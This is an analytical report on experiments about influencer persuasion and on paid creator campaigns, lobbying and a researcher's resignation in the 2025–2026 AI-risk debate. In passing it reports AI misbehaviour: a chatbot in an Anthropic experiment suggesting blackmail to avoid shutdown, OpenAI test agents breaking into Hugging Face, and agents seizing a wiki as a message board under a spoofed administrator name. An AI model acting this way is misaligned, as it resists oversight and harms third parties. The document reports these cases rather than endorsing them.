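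Followers of political creators thought slightly better of the Democrats and were several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. The creators had no detectable effect on whether people registered, voted or went to protests. Turnout in 2024 was very high, which left fewer people to mobilise, and the groups may also have been too small to detect a rise of two or three points. Trust in scientists, doctors, journalists and election officials rose a little among followers of political creators, but at least as much among followers of non-political ones, so political videos probably weren't the cause.

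The donation result comes closest to measuring behaviour, although participants were giving away the researchers' money. In January, they chose how to divide $100 among ten organisations (four liberal, four conservative and two non-political), and the researchers paid out 50 of the choices at random. Followers of mostly apolitical creators were 12 percentage points more likely than the control group to support a liberal cause. The placebo group showed about half that rise, and the newsletter alone raised support by 5 points. A broader measure, which also counts gifts to conservative causes, shows a more reliable difference of 0.16 standard deviations (margin of error 0.13) between followers of mostly apolitical creators and the placebo group.

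### Persuasion by people who seldom discuss politics

The effects of political and mostly apolitical creators on policy views and donations were too similar to tell apart. Someone who watched 60 videos would have seen about 46 political ones if the videos came from political creators, but only about 12 if they came from mostly apolitical creators. Chmel and colleagues conclude that creators who seldom discuss politics persuade more per political video, and that campaigns could save money by working with them.

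Their explanation is trust, which grows as followers come to feel that they know a creator (psychologists call this a parasocial relationship). Participants who followed the mostly apolitical creators rated them as more informative and trustworthy than other participants rated the political or non-political creators. Persuasion was greatest among people who felt most connected to their creators. People kept watching after the payments stopped, which suggests that some had come to like the creators.

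The researchers assigned creators at random, but people's trust in those creators was not random. People may trust a creator because they already agree with them, and people who trust easily may be easier for anyone to persuade. A simpler explanation for the advantage per video is that the first dozen political videos may have most of the effect, whoever makes them, and the next 34 may add little. The two kinds of creator also made different videos. The initiative gave its creators fact-checked material on a few issues, while most of the political creators commented on the news. To separate the effects of trust and content, an experiment would need both kinds of creator to deliver the same message.

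### What the feed adds

Chmel and colleagues changed whom people followed but left the rest of the feed to the platforms, whereas Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) changed the feed itself in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to either a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Nature Asia reports that the study had 4,965 participants and that a browser extension recorded what appeared in their feeds. The algorithm showed people more conservative and activist posts and fewer posts from traditional news outlets.

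Moving people from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic feed made them more conservative on some questions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

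Following also helps explain this difference. The algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, and many followed them, so those accounts stayed in the chronological feed after the researchers turned the algorithm off. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, adds that people's party loyalties didn't change, perhaps because those take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

The algorithm changed which issues people thought were important, while Chmel and colleagues found no consistent change of that kind. A whole feed may be able to shift people's priorities when five creators among hundreds of other accounts can't. That should worry anyone who plans to reach the public through a few good accounts, because the platform also chooses what else people see.

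### Four minutes on an imitation TikTok

Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, accepted an unrealistically short exposure in order to control everything that appeared on the screen. They built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some saw real videos by influencers who praise China, some saw videos from Chinese state media, and some saw unrelated entertainment. A fifth of the participants had to watch every video in full. The others could scroll past any video, as on TikTok, and their feeds mixed the videos about China with unrelated ones.

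The influencers improved people's opinion of China and of its economy, culture and political system. State media made opinions of China worse among people who could scroll, and made viewers angrier. Incerti and colleagues had predicted that both would improve opinions of China. They estimated the effect of each extra minute watched using a version of the division in the invented example above. A minute of influencer videos raised favourability by about 0.1 on a four-point scale, equivalent to one person in ten moving up one point, and a minute of state media lowered it by about 0.05. The assumption behind the division is easier to accept here because the researchers controlled the whole feed.

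People watched the influencers and the state broadcasters for about as long, so the influencers' advantage did not come from holding attention better. The most persuasive influencer videos showed modern cities, electric cars and impressive infrastructure, while the state media videos that did most harm criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power. Incerti and colleagues accept that, because the content differed, they can't separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message. The videos did not affect whether people signed a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen massacre. Nobody surveyed participants again later, so the change in opinion may have been brief.

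### Would this work for AI risk or effective altruism?

None of the three teams tested messages about AI risk or effective altruism, so any lesson for these movements depends on how similar the subjects are. The most encouraging similarity is that the X experiment changed opinions on particular issues but not party loyalties. Most people have never tied their view of AI extinction to a party, and many have hardly thought about it. At Harvard, the listeners who knew least about the arguments changed their estimates most. Voters in 2024 had already heard a great deal from both sides, and creators might have more influence on a subject people have heard less about. The initiative's videos were also deliberately non-partisan, as most AI safety videos try to be.

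But familiarity also helps persuasion. A viewer who leans left can adopt a progressive creator's position on the minimum wage because it fits views the viewer already holds. Chmel and colleagues think that an openly partisan style may help people make this connection. Someone who hears for the first time that AI systems might escape human control has no similar views to connect it to, and has to follow the argument. The creators' success in teaching people which state Walz governed is therefore weak evidence that they could teach instrumental convergence.

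Five months of following progressive creators left people's ranking of issues roughly unchanged. That is relevant to AI safety because many Americans who reject warnings about AI extinction think other problems matter more. Following the creators also didn't get people to vote or protest, which campaigners who want a mass movement need. The prospects look better for a charity that wants donations, though it would be asking people for their own money. Chmel and colleagues also cite a month-long experiment on college students that found no change in attitudes.

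The China experiment suggests that an independent creator might do better than an organisation's official account, which would fit Grace Adams's experience at Giving What We Can. But its most persuasive videos were cheerful, and it is hard to make a warning about extinction cheerful. AI safety videos also have to attract viewers without paying them $20 a quiz. However, Chmel and colleagues point out that people who choose a creator for themselves probably come to trust that creator more than people who were paid, so their results may understate how much a popular channel influences its regular viewers.

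Repeating the experiment with AI safety creators would test this directly. Quiz-takers won 63% of the available prizes, or about $113 each, so a group of 360 cost about $41,000. A group that size would be too small, because effects of 0.1 standard deviations were barely detectable in the original. Four times as many people would halve the margins of error and cost about $163,000 in prizes, roughly what 80,000 Hours spent on one of its first two videos.

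The finding about mostly apolitical creators is the most attractive to AI campaigns, some of which have since hired lifestyle creators. The creators in the experiment had a year-long arrangement with the initiative and chose their own topics and words, which is quite different from reading out a sponsor's message once. They were also new to their followers, who had no fixed expectations about the videos' topics. Chmel and colleagues mention a study of Instagram influencers who lost the interest of their most loyal followers when they suddenly began posting about politics after the war between Israel and Hamas broke out.

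## Paid creators on both sides of the AI debate, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, organisations on both sides of the AI debate began paying established creators to promote their messages. Both sides were trying to reach audiences who already trusted those creators. Some of these organisations want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in nearly everything. Others are funded by AI investors and executives who want light regulation.

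### Paying for warnings

ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants the ban, has drawn far more views on other people's channels than on its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

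ControlAI (2026) counted 14 videos made with creators between December 2024 and January 2026, on channels with more than 20 million subscribers in total. That total doesn't measure how many people watched the videos, and it counts someone who subscribes to three of the channels three times. ControlAI did not give the cost of the videos alongside these results, so they can't be used to compare the videos with the independent channels on viewer-minutes per dollar. ControlAI also offers online tools for writing to lawmakers, like the one that Siliconversations' viewers used. Over the same period, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States used these tools to send over 160,000 messages, or about five each.

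The Future of Life Institute funds creators more broadly. By April 2026 its digital media accelerator had funded 30 projects, and it planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, a separate program in Berkeley, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks. It required 60% of their output to be about AI's effects on society, but not necessarily about extinction risk. Janet Oganah, whose TikTok audience is about 70% women, mostly makes videos about AI and work.

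At the fellowship's closing event, Drew Spartz of AI Species described a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. The fellows were learning how to get warnings seen on social media, and in this case the more alarming title drew far more viewers.

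The institute's largest campaign looks more like ordinary political advertising. Press reports such as *Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) described an $8 million campaign. The institute's announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), listed $8 million as the maximum, starting with a six- or seven-figure sum in each of Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The campaign promised to tell the stories of everyday Americans, and Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, spoke in its support. The announcement did not mention paying workers, parents or teachers to appear.

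One advertisement praises the hands that built America and argues that a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work. Hardin's announcement mentions jobs, children and privacy but not extinction. That fits the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which jobs and children did best and extinction came last. A viewer could therefore support everything in the campaign without learning what its sponsor fears most.

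### The industry's offers

Leading the Future, the AI industry's political network, is a super PAC, so it can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *The Influence Machine*, by itbb, puts its contributions and commitments at more than $140 million. Its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, began preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign in October 2025. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described the campaign's aim as federal regulation of AI in place of state regulation.

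In April 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 began offering creators $5,000 per video on the group's behalf. It approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and she exposed the campaign in *WIRED* in May. SM4 was looking for lifestyle and family creators, mostly women, whose audiences leaned left. The brief included sample scripts about China taking American jobs, one of which ended "I'm Team USA!!!"

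IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes two phases of a paid influencer campaign. In the first, creators praised American AI while showing family routines or giving productivity tips. Some labelled these posts as advertisements, though they did not always make clear who was paying. The second phase presented China as a danger to jobs, data privacy and national security, with suggestions that creators talk about it while cooking or looking after their children. Some creators refused because they disliked turning home videos into political messages.

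People who support the message reply that competition with China is real. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million, which helped finance the network behind the videos. OpenAI told *WIRED* that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no money or other support. It later added that Brockman and his wife had acted in a personal capacity. The newsletter Obsolete, whose writer is a critic of OpenAI, notes that Build American AI's director called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter. OpenAI again denied funding the group. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, says he helped set up the super PAC but has no part in its daily decisions.

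### Two accounts that argued with each other

In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors the AI industry, linked the super PAC to X accounts whose owners hid their identities. One, "Doomers are dumb", appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers. It posted generic jokes until October, when Build American AI began campaigning in public. Then it started posting constantly about AI and arguing with "Jonathan Doomer", who claimed to have quit his job to warn people about the technology. Both accounts began posting about AI on the same day.

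The Doomer account's posts were often extreme. Two weeks before the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house, it posted a picture of an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911". After the attack, Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". If Lorenz and Johnston are right, the industry's allies were producing some of the rhetoric that the industry blamed on its opponents, and people who judged the AI safety movement by that account were relying on a parody.

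The dates are suggestive, but they don't prove who ran the accounts or who knew about it. In a related case, Johnston reported that a contractor for Build American AI was using AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor seemed to have used the service without its knowledge, and that it had dropped the vendor. This may be true, but a chain of contractors can also let a sponsor say that it didn't know.

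### Tracking links on X

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on 16 November 2026, made the broadest claim about hidden payments. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" been paid to promote articles in at least two dozen campaigns about AI.

Dowdell followed the links in their posts. The links went through an intermediate web address, which contained a code for the creator and the campaign, before reaching the article. Some of the final addresses listed Urban Legend, a marketing firm that works with right-wing influencers, as the source of the visit. Under the firm's 2023 terms, creators earn a fee for each click, sign-up or donation. One influencer who had shared over a hundred such links also invited her followers to become paid influencers through the firm.

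This is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but weaker evidence about who commissioned them. One post was labeled an advertisement and named Build American AI. Dowdell linked other posts to Innovation Council Action, a group with ties to Donald Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, partly because they promoted articles by one of its staff. Urban Legend declined to comment, and the websites that published the promoted articles did not reply.

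The campaigns' messages also varied. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", a message Brockman probably would not have funded. Others defended Nvidia's chip sales to China, while SM4's scripts warned about China. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI.

Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, which is a party to this debate. Johnston's work on the fake accounts came from the same organisation, and Woodhouse, in *Guess Who Doesn’t Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?*, says that the Midas Project employs him to make YouTube videos about AI risk. The Midas Project has an obvious reason to look harder at the industry's influencers than at ControlAI's, but it published its data with links, so readers can check the central finding themselves. They have more reason for caution about an earlier Model Republic report on influencers who posted nearly identical complaints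 about AI regulation. According to Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations*, that report's claim about which firm was responsible was a reasonable guess.

### What creators have to disclose

American law treats paid opinions about products more strictly than paid opinions about politics. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, expects anyone who recommends a product to clearly disclose any payment from the seller. The Federal Election Commission requires campaigns and political funds to report their spending and to label advertisements they pay platforms to run. It does not require creators paid by a campaign to tell their followers.

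Suppose a company or group pays a creator $5,000 for each of three videos. In the first, she recommends a chatbot subscription and has to disclose the payment. In the second, she urges people to vote against a candidate. She doesn't have to disclose the payment, and although the sponsor has to report the expense, the report may show only a payment to a marketing agency. In the third, she says that America must beat China in AI, or that AI could kill everyone. That video doesn't promote a product or mention a candidate, so in most cases neither the Federal Trade Commission's nor the Federal Election Commission's rules apply. If the sponsor is a nonprofit like Build American AI, it doesn't have to publish its donors' names either.

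The boundary isn't always clear. A creator who praises American AI while demonstrating a particular company's chatbot could be advertising a product, and the law on state and foreign creators may differ. But the third video is typical of this debate, and the gap applies equally to warnings about extinction and praise for American technology.

### Whether payment spoils the message

Critics of secret payments argue that the payments harm honest creators as well as viewers. The five-month experiment suggested that creators' influence depends partly on trust. Someone who learns that a sponsor paid a favourite creator $5,000 for an opinion about AI has reason to doubt other creators too, even those who have never taken money.

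Hank Green runs SciShow, which took ControlAI's sponsorship, and he interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his personal channel without a sponsor. A blogger at fromjason.xyz still described the interview as promotion for the book, and thought Green's next video repeated technology executives' talking points. Green says he wants his audience to hear many views and has also interviewed critics of AI hype. He told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI's money did not buy his agreement, though a sponsor can benefit from a video even if its presenter has doubts.

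ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, defends the strategy by arguing that the public knows very little about the danger and gets much of its information from creators. ControlAI also openly lists its creator videos among its achievements, but a total in an annual report doesn't help someone watching one of the videos. A clear label saying who paid and whether they approved the script would be a better defence of any particular video.

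The physicist and science YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said in September 2026 that someone had offered her money to say that AI will kill us. There seems to be no independent confirmation of who made the offer or what the contract would have required. An offer to sponsor a video about AI risk and leave the conclusion to her would be much like Green's arrangement, while one that required her to predict human extinction would be closer to SM4's scripts and would support the critics' worst suspicions of the safety side. Her account is a reason for safety groups to publish their standard contracts, but it isn't yet evidence about any particular group.

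Sacks made a broader accusation in 2025, when he blamed "propaganda money" for the public's dislike of AI. According to Fortune (2025), he mainly meant money from effective altruists. Funders close to the movement have paid for a great deal of AI safety work, including videos. But Obsolete argues that if money could buy as much attention as Jacob Coxon's resignation post received, the AI industry would have a much better image. People still became suspicious of Coxon after a report that a communications firm had helped arrange his interviews, which is summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*.

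### Did the campaigns change opinions?

No group on either side seems to have published a test of whether its videos changed anyone's mind. The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters ten days after its $8 million advertising campaign began. The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. The poll shows that the institute chose popular positions, but it can't show what the campaign achieved, because it was national while the advertisements started in five states, and there was no earlier round for comparison.

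The institute could easily have built a proper test into the campaign by choosing at random which Iowa counties saw the advertisements first and polling the others at the same time for comparison. SM4's clients could have run the same kind of test on their creators' followers, and perhaps they did so privately.

Election results are weak evidence of either side's influence, because political funds tend to back candidates who are likely to win anyway. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future, a pro-industry fund, won their primaries, one lost, and two had not yet faced voters. Alex Bores, whom the fund opposed in New York, lost. Most of the candidates backed by Public First Action, a fund on the other side, also won.

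Public opinion moved against the industry despite its larger budget. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll followed a summer of alarming incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and a year of advertising by both sides, so it can't separate the effects of the incidents from those of the advertising.

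### Messages, meetings and bills

The best records of influence on lawmakers come from ControlAI, and they separate what its online audience did from what its staff did. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) examines the British campaign. lgonza and a co-writer disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI commented on a draft. They also want donors to give ControlAI more money.

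ControlAI's British subscribers sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails. lgonza credits these emails with only about five to ten signatures on ControlAI's statement, or at best one for every thousand emails. Three members of staff held more than 160 meetings, and by May 2026 the statement had 125 signatures. About half of the politicians who met with staff and were not already supporters signed afterwards. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to persuasion, and the emails may have helped to secure some of the meetings. Even so, the difference is too large for these factors to explain, and the meetings produced most of the signatures.

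Signing was also a fairly small commitment. The statement says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but it doesn't call for a ban. lgonza compared the campaign with eight others, including these three:

| Campaign | Politicians who signed | Time | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, including 32 from devolved legislatures | 16 months | Private briefings |
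| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | About 5.5 years | Pressure from constituents |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | About 12 months | Public pressure and local referendums |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | Mass letter-writing and a coalition of charities |

ControlAI gathered signatures quickly for a small group with an unfamiliar cause. The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth ran from 2005, got the law it asked for after about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, while ControlAI's tools had reached 30,000 people across two countries. The Big Ask is some evidence that mass messages can matter when there are enough of them and the public already accepts the problem. ControlAI had also concentrated on backbenchers. Companies and other supporters of AI had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one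 for ControlAI.

The campaign's influence on the text of bills is easier to document. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted an amendment with its advice that would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI then wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Sobel introduced on 8 September. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence and restrict the systems that might lead to it. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

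Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law without government support. Another legal commentary, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, describes such bills as a way to raise awareness and pressure ministers. By that standard the bill has had some effect, since it gave newspapers and MPs a specific proposal to debate.

ControlAI had less to do with the American bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced later in September. Ji (2026) first claimed, in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, that ControlAI had drafted both bills. He later corrected this because *TIME* had reported only that the group wrote the British bill and "consulted on" the American one. Ji still objects that neither sponsor's press materials mentioned ControlAI, though Sobel thanked the group in the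 House of Commons. His complaint resembles the one about influencers. Campaign groups often help draft bills, but voters can judge a proposal better if they know who wrote it.

The contents of the American bill also suggest a limited role. Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI shared with congressional offices of both parties a draft that would ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue. The bill from Sanders and Casar would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

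Casar seems to have become convinced of the danger through the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Zvi Mowshowitz traces Casar's concern directly to it in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, and thinks that the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation then made many other lawmakers eager for meetings. Coxon's post can't have prompted either bill, because he published it on the day Sobel introduced his bill, and Sanders had announced his plans the week before. The Hugging Face attack became public in July, early enough to have influenced both. Nobody has traced either bill to a paid video, though a sponsored episode might have made some constituents or staff more receptive.

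Both American bills were still in committee in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Democrats have since won majorities in both houses, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, wants the ban to be a priority from the first day. Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January, and it would still need Trump's signature. He opposes sweeping federal oversight of AI.

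## Jacob Coxon's resignation post of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven tweets that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. His X account had few earlier posts, but the thread became the most widely seen warning about AI that year.

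Coxon opened by accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that can improve itself. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces the next tweets. In them he predicted systems that could hack anything, and wrote that people in the industry earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Croatian site Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* translates most of the rest. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down together, and thought that stopping a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. According to Mint's *Researcher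 Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he ended by asking other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind.

### The first two weeks

The *Wall Street Journal* published the story before Coxon posted about it on X. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, says the newspaper's exclusive appeared just before 8 p.m. Eastern time. *Follow the Power*, from the partisan newsletter amuse on X, puts the article at 7:46 p.m. and Coxon's first tweet at 8:04. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly at 9:27. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

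Other colleagues also backed Coxon's warning. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (The Next Web) reports that scientists at OpenAI backed the warning too, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop".

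On Wednesday Coxon spoke to Axios and to Bret Baier of Fox News, and PBS News Hour opened its programme with his resignation. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* described a "freakout on Capitol Hill". By Thursday Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, had called the risk "scary as hell".

Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Within five days its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan for the company to keep building. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) concluded from this that the two men had never disagreed about the facts. Asianet Newsable reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk also called for "pacing" the most advanced AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued against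 a broad slowdown, and President Trump rejected the warnings.

### What 170 million views means

The post's view count rose quickly and then almost stopped rising. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported 115 million views on 9 September, Forlini (2026) reported 150 million the next afternoon, and paddo reported 169 million on 13 September. The count was only a little above 170 million when Asianet Newsable wrote about the post after 24 September, so about two-thirds of the views came within roughly a day.

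Several news organisations treated these views as a count of people. Fortune (2026) and PBS both carried a report that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. X doesn't publish the number of people who saw a post. Its view count includes people who scrolled past and can count the same person several times. If the average viewer saw the post three times, 170 million views would have come from about 57 million people. Many of them live outside the United States and can't vote for Cruz or anyone else in Congress.

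X also counts views separately for each tweet, so the large figure that some reporters gave for the whole thread probably belongs to the opening tweet. Forlini complained that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do about the danger. Coxon did make proposals, but they came in the sixth of seven tweets. Readers drop out along a thread, so most people who saw the post probably never reached them. Coxon's one direct appeal was to AI researchers, and he seems to have asked nothing of the public. Siliconversations, by contrast, had built a video around one request to its viewers.

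### Why this messenger

Better-known insiders had said similar things to much smaller audiences. Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, got 6.1 million views when he resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. Lichtenberg reports that Sharma's letter got about 1 million views in 48 hours, while The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* reports more than 7 million, perhaps because it counted later. Coxon was junior to both men. Being an insider may have been necessary for him to be heard, but it can't explain why his audience was at least twenty times larger than theirs.

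Coxon's story was more compelling because he left Anthropic before his shares vested, or became his to keep. He told Axios that he had worked there for four months and that employees have to stay for six before their shares vest. People often accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful, but Coxon could say that he no longer gained anything if Anthropic's value went up. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but campaigning to slow AI development seems unlikely to make them more valuable.

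However, most of the views came before people knew about the shares. Axios first reported them on 9 September, when the post already had 115 million views. The news may have made Coxon more convincing in later interviews, but it can't have caused the initial spread.

Some critics dispute that Coxon worked at Anthropic for four months, a figure Axios got from Coxon himself. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) quotes a commentator who claimed, based partly on a photograph taken at a conference in July, that Coxon had spent less than two months at the company. If the commentator is right, Coxon was further from receiving his shares than he said, but he still left without them.

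The support from current staff probably mattered more. Coxon had already left, whereas Hubinger and Benton agreed with him publicly while still working at Anthropic. Mowshowitz argues that if companies were using fear as marketing, they wouldn't discourage employees from talking about extinction, and worried staff wouldn't need to resign before speaking. Hubinger's reply is a counterexample to the second point, because he spoke without resigning, but it also makes Coxon's description of his colleagues' beliefs much more credible.

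Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared it would under pressure. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, objected that Coxon had brought no hidden memo or incident, only a forecast. That is correct, and it limits how much his inside knowledge should count. He was in a good position to know what researchers say in private, but he was guessing like everybody else about whether AI will kill everyone by 2030, though with more information than most.

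Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long promoted human-level AI, accepts in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon's fear is sincere, but objects that Coxon already belonged to the effective altruist network before he joined either company. Townhall found that in 2022 Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, whose money also funds Coefficient Giving. A warning from someone who expected a catastrophe before taking the job is weaker evidence than one from someone who took the job unworried and became frightened there. The same applies to warnings from anyone at Anthropic who joined because they were already worried about AI.

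### What the polls show

Many Americans were uneasy about AI years before the post. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked national samples whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and was still 50% among about 5,000 adults in June 2025. Pew asks the question only about once a year, so its polls can't show what happened in one week of September 2026.

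Public opinion of AI was also harsh just before the post. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which AI had a lower net favourability rating among voters than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Tech Policy Press mentions another poll in which eight in ten Americans wanted human control of AI to come before speed. After the post, Mowshowitz quoted a headline that put support for slowing or stopping AI development at nearly eight in ten. The questions differ, so the two figures don't measure a change, but they suggest that most people who wanted more caution in late September already wanted it before they heard of Coxon.

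The evidence for a sudden shift concerns salience, or how important people rate an issue compared with others. David Shor, a Democratic pollster, reported in September that the salience of AI had increased as much in the past week as in the previous year. In the same update, 80% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job loss within five to ten years, and 64% that it could threaten humanity's survival. According to Shor, AI now ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.

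A one-week rise as large as a whole year's can still be small if little changed during the year. If the share of voters who called AI very important had risen from 20% to 22% over twelve months and then to 24% in a week, that would fit Shor's description, and AI could still rank below twenty other issues. The update that Mowshowitz quotes doesn't give the size of the rise, the number of people questioned, the dates or the wording of the question. The sample size matters a lot because two random samples of 1,000 voters can easily differ by three or four points by chance. Mowshowitz quoted Shor around the end of September, so the week may not be the one in which Coxon resigned.

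Mowshowitz welcomes the change but concedes that AI is still a low priority for voters. People can tell a pollster that AI might end humanity and still base their vote on prices.

Shor doesn't seem to have published a later reading showing whether the rise lasted. The closest substitute is NBC's November exit poll, which is some evidence that concern lasted two months. But its question combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about an electricity bill could have said yes without having heard of Coxon.

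### The Hugging Face breach and other causes

Two months before the post, OpenAI had given people a concrete reason for alarm. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents it was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, reported in late August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Lichtenberg notes that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

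A few days before Coxon's resignation post, the public also learned that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how one account imitated the administrator's name by swapping in a Cyrillic letter. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person, but the headlines used it anyway.

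These causes are hard to separate from the post because it was partly about them. Coxon cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to think companies might now agree to slow down, so a reader who took him seriously because of the attack was responding to both the attack and the post.

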